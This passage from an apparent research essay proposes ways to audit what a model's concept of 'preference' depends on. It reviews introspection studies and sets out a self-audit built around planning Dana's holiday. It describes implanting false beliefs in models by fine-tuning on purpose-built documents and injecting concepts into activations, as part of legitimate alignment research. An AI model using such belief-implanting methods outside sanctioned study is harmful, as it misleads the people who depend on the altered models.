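Training worked better for some claims than for others. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This is a serious limitation, because the platitudes that matter most to a concept are often the most obvious ones. If a concept survives the training, the auditor has to check whether the model ever gave up the platitude.

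Suppose the goal is to satisfy people's preferences. One platitude about preferences is that people have them before anybody asks. An auditor could test whether a model's use of the concept depends on this platitude by applying Ramsey's difference test to behaviour instead of sentences. The auditor would train one copy of the model on documents reporting that people's choices depend entirely on the order in which they see the options. A second copy would get the same number of documents about an unrelated false claim, as a control for the effects of the training itself. Both copies would then plan a holiday for Dana, who chose the mountains over the beach last year. If only the first copy ignored that choice, its use of the concept would depend on the platitude. If both booked the mountains, and the first copy really had the new belief, the platitude would be something the model believed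 about preferences but did not need in order to use the concept.

The documents would have to be narrower than the ones Slocum and colleagues used, which described the false claim's background and consequences in detail. Some of the apparent spread may therefore have come from the documents themselves. In an audit, no document should mention preferences or advise anyone on how to plan for other people. Even then, training on tens of thousands of documents might give the model a new concept instead of revealing what the old one depended on.

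### What models can report about themselves

Training a separate copy of the model for every platitude takes a lot of compute. It would be much easier to ask the model which platitudes its concept depends on, if we could trust the answer.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence. Fine-tuning, a round of further training, taught models to make choices by giving particular weights to different attributes. The models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge. Training the models to explain their decisions made the reports more accurate, including reports about decisions they had not learned through fine-tuning. An auditor would similarly want to know how much weight each platitude carries. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points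 out that the reports might still come from stored knowledge about the model instead of live observation of its workings. An auditor could accept either source if the reports were accurate.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) is less encouraging. It tested whether models could identify the smallest change to a case that would reverse their own decision. Models could produce changes that reversed it, but only by making them so large that success was trivial. They did not try to predict their own response to the altered case unless told to, and telling them didn't significantly improve the results. This matters for an audit, because asking a model which single claim a concept cannot do without also means asking it for the smallest change that would reverse a decision.

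Other researchers have asked whether a model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't work out. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had models predict, for example, a particular word in their next answer or the decision they would reach after reasoning through a moral dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, but a model that did well on one task often did poorly on another. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' judgements about sentences with the probabilities they gave those sentences. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. The overview calls the overall evidence mixed.

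In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested models' self-reports by changing their internal states. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, while a model was working on something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

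Singh and colleagues objected that the models might only be detecting that something was unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone changing its activations. Four openly available models often reported an injection anyway, even when the instructions explained the difference. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) later identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and where it says the intervention occurred. This is better evidence that such reports have an internal cause.

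Noticing an injected concept is much easier than knowing what a concept depends on. But Lindsey's requirement that an introspective report be *grounded* is useful here. A report is grounded if it would have been different had the internal state been different. A model's description of its concept of preference could be accurate without being grounded, if it came only from a good description of most people's concept in the training data.

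### A proposed self-audit

These methods could be combined into a self-audit, though none of the studies above did this. The proposal below continues to use the goal of satisfying people's preferences as its example.

1. In several separate conversations, the auditor asks the model what it takes for granted about preferences, and keeps the claims that recur. They might include that people have preferences before anybody asks, that preferences help cause choices, and that people usually know their own.
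2. For each claim, the auditor asks the model to suppose that it is false and the others are true. The model then says separately whether it accepts "There are no preferences" and whether it accepts "Preferences are different from what we thought". It may accept both, as some people did with the catoblepas.
3. In new conversations, the model gets practical tasks, such as planning Dana's holiday. The tasks include evidence that the claim is false but never use the word "preference". The auditor varies the details, as in the method of cases.
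4. For the claims that seem to matter most, the auditor trains copies of the model on documents in which the claim is false, and repeats the tasks.
5. The auditor compares the answers from the second step with the behaviour in the third and fourth.

For the claim that people have preferences before anybody asks, the comparison might look like this:

| What the model says if the claim is false | Behaviour that would match |
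|---|---|
| There are no preferences | It stops treating Dana's past choices as a guide to what would suit her |
| Preferences are different from what we thought | It still uses her past choices, but allows for the order in which she saw the options |
| Neither | It plans the holiday exactly as before |

The self-audit would fail if the model's answers in the second step changed whenever the auditor reworded the question, or if they predicted its behaviour no better than a simple rule. Suppose the list has ten claims, and the model's behaviour shows that its concept survives the loss of eight. A model that always answered "different from what we thought" would be right eight times out of ten, so the answers would have to be right more than 80% of the time to be evidence of self-knowledge.

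As a control, another model should try to make the same predictions from the list alone. If it did as well as the model under audit, the audited model's answers would reflect general knowledge about preferences instead of self-knowledge.

A list that merely repeats human textbooks is harder to detect. It can look excellent, and it may even match the model's behaviour if the model uses the concept as most people do. To expose it, the auditor could train a copy of the model on examples that change how it uses the concept, without describing the new use. The examples might teach it to ignore what people choose and go only by what they say they want. If the copy then planned holidays in the new way but still listed "preferences help cause choices" as essential, its list would not be based on its own use of the concept.

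The auditor could also start with an invented concept. Researchers would decide which claims about it were essential and which hardly mattered, then teach it to the model through examples, much as the fine-tuned models learned particular weights, so they would know the right answers. If the model failed this test, we would have little reason to trust its audit of "preference". Passing would be weaker evidence, because with a familiar word the model can always repeat an answer people have already given.
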